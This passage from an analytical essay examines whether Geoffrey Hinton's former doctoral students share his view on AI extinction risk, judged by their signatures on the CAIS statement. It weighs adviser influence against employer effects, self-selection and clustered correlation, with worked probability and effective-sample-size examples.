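Former doctoral students of another neural network pioneer, such as Bengio or Schmidhuber, would be a reasonable comparison group. Whoever makes the comparison should complete both lists of students before checking who signed, since they could otherwise easily overlook students who left the field, for example to go into banking.

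However, comparing only equally famous people could hide part of the effect of training with Hinton. A doctorate with him probably helped some of these people become famous, and that fame may have led to an invitation to sign.

### Do students follow their advisers?

Hinton signed the CAIS statement, but 37 of his 39 doctoral graduates did not. Osindero did sign, but Dayan, who co-supervised him with Hinton according to the University of Toronto list, is not among the signatories. If researchers took their views on AI risk from whoever trained them, students and advisers should usually end up on the same side.

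Two pairs might show the same thing among the students of people Hinton trained. Tony Wu signed but Ba didn't, and David Duvenaud signed but Ghahramani didn't. However, no record found so far confirms that Ba supervised Wu, his fellow co-founder at xAI, or that Ghahramani supervised Duvenaud. Other signers with Toronto connections, such as Roger Grosse, Chris Maddison and Mengye Ren, may also have trained under someone in the lineage, but their supervisors are also unconfirmed.

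Confirming these links would show little about advisers' influence, because working back from a list of signers to their advisers turns up only students who signed. Suppose an adviser has had ten students, and each has a 10% chance of signing whatever the adviser thinks. The chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So even if advisers had no influence, we would expect to find cases where a single student signed and the adviser didn't. To measure influence, someone would have to count all the students of both advisers who signed and advisers who didn't.

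Hinton's co-authors show how easily a few examples can mislead. Hinton wrote the 2006 paper on deep belief networks with Osindero and Teh. Both studied under him and later worked at DeepMind, but only Osindero is on the CAIS list. Hinton wrote the main paper on dropout with Sutskever, Salakhutdinov, Krizhevsky and Nitish Srivastava, and of the five, only he and Sutskever are on the list. Someone looking at these papers might conclude that working closely with Hinton makes little difference.

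A 2023 paper on training methods suggests the opposite, since three of its four authors (Hinton, Kornblith and Ren) signed. But Hinton's CV lists more than 300 publications, so one can find a paper to support almost any conclusion.

### Training, employers and personal choice

Employers explain the known stances at least as well as training does. When the CAIS statement came out, Sutskever was at OpenAI and Osindero was at Google DeepMind, and the heads of both companies signed. LeCun was at Meta, whose leaders did not sign. All three trained under Hinton, so their training can't explain why they differ.

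This doesn't show that their employers shaped their views. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and LeCun led Meta's AI research, so each may have influenced his company more than it influenced him. People also choose jobs partly because they agree with the leadership. There are also exceptions, such as Mnih, who worked at the same company as Osindero but isn't on the list.

Differences in where trainees work can also make training seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose 30% of senior researchers at frontier AI companies sign a statement and 2% of researchers elsewhere do, no matter who trained them. If a supervisor has 50 former trainees and ten work at frontier companies, we would expect about 3.8 signatures (10 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.02). For a supervisor with 50 former trainees but only two at frontier companies, we would expect about 1.6. The first supervisor would seem to have produced more than twice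 as many worried researchers, even though neither had influenced anyone's opinion.

Comparing people within the same company would only partly solve this problem, because Hinton's training also helped to decide where some of them worked. In November 2012 he founded a start-up, DNNresearch, with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and they sold its technology to Google four months later. If the laboratories where Sutskever worked afterwards helped shape his views, part of that influence goes back to Hinton, and comparing Sutskever only with colleagues at the same laboratory would leave it out.

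Self-selection began even earlier, when these people chose to study with Hinton. For much of his career, many experts dismissed neural networks, so working with him might have attracted people who would later be willing to take unpopular positions. This explanation would fit Sutskever, who warned of extinction while helping to run an AI company, and LeCun, who publicly disagrees with the two researchers who shared his Turing Award. Because it fits both equally well, it doesn't help predict what Teh or Zemel thinks.

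Hinton's trainees also influenced one another. The University of Toronto list gives a second adviser for eight of them. It omits at least one other, Roweis, who co-supervised Salakhutdinov according to NYU's *Students, Postdocs and Other Collaborators*. Five of these nine trainees had a second adviser who was also trained by Hinton: Dayan for Osindero, Roweis for Salakhutdinov and Graham Taylor, and Salakhutdinov for Srivastava and Yichuan Tang. Ghahramani's own list, the University of Cambridge's *Former Students and Postdocs*, includes Roweis and Carl Rasmussen, who took his doctorate under Hinton in 1996.

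If people who trained together tend to think alike, each one adds less information than an independent case would. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the size of each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is how strongly views within a cluster are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Nobody has measured *ρ* for Hinton's students. If they fell into cohorts of about five with a correlation of 0.3, the 39 would provide only as much information as about 18 independent cases, and the interval of 1% to 17% for their signing rate would be too narrow.
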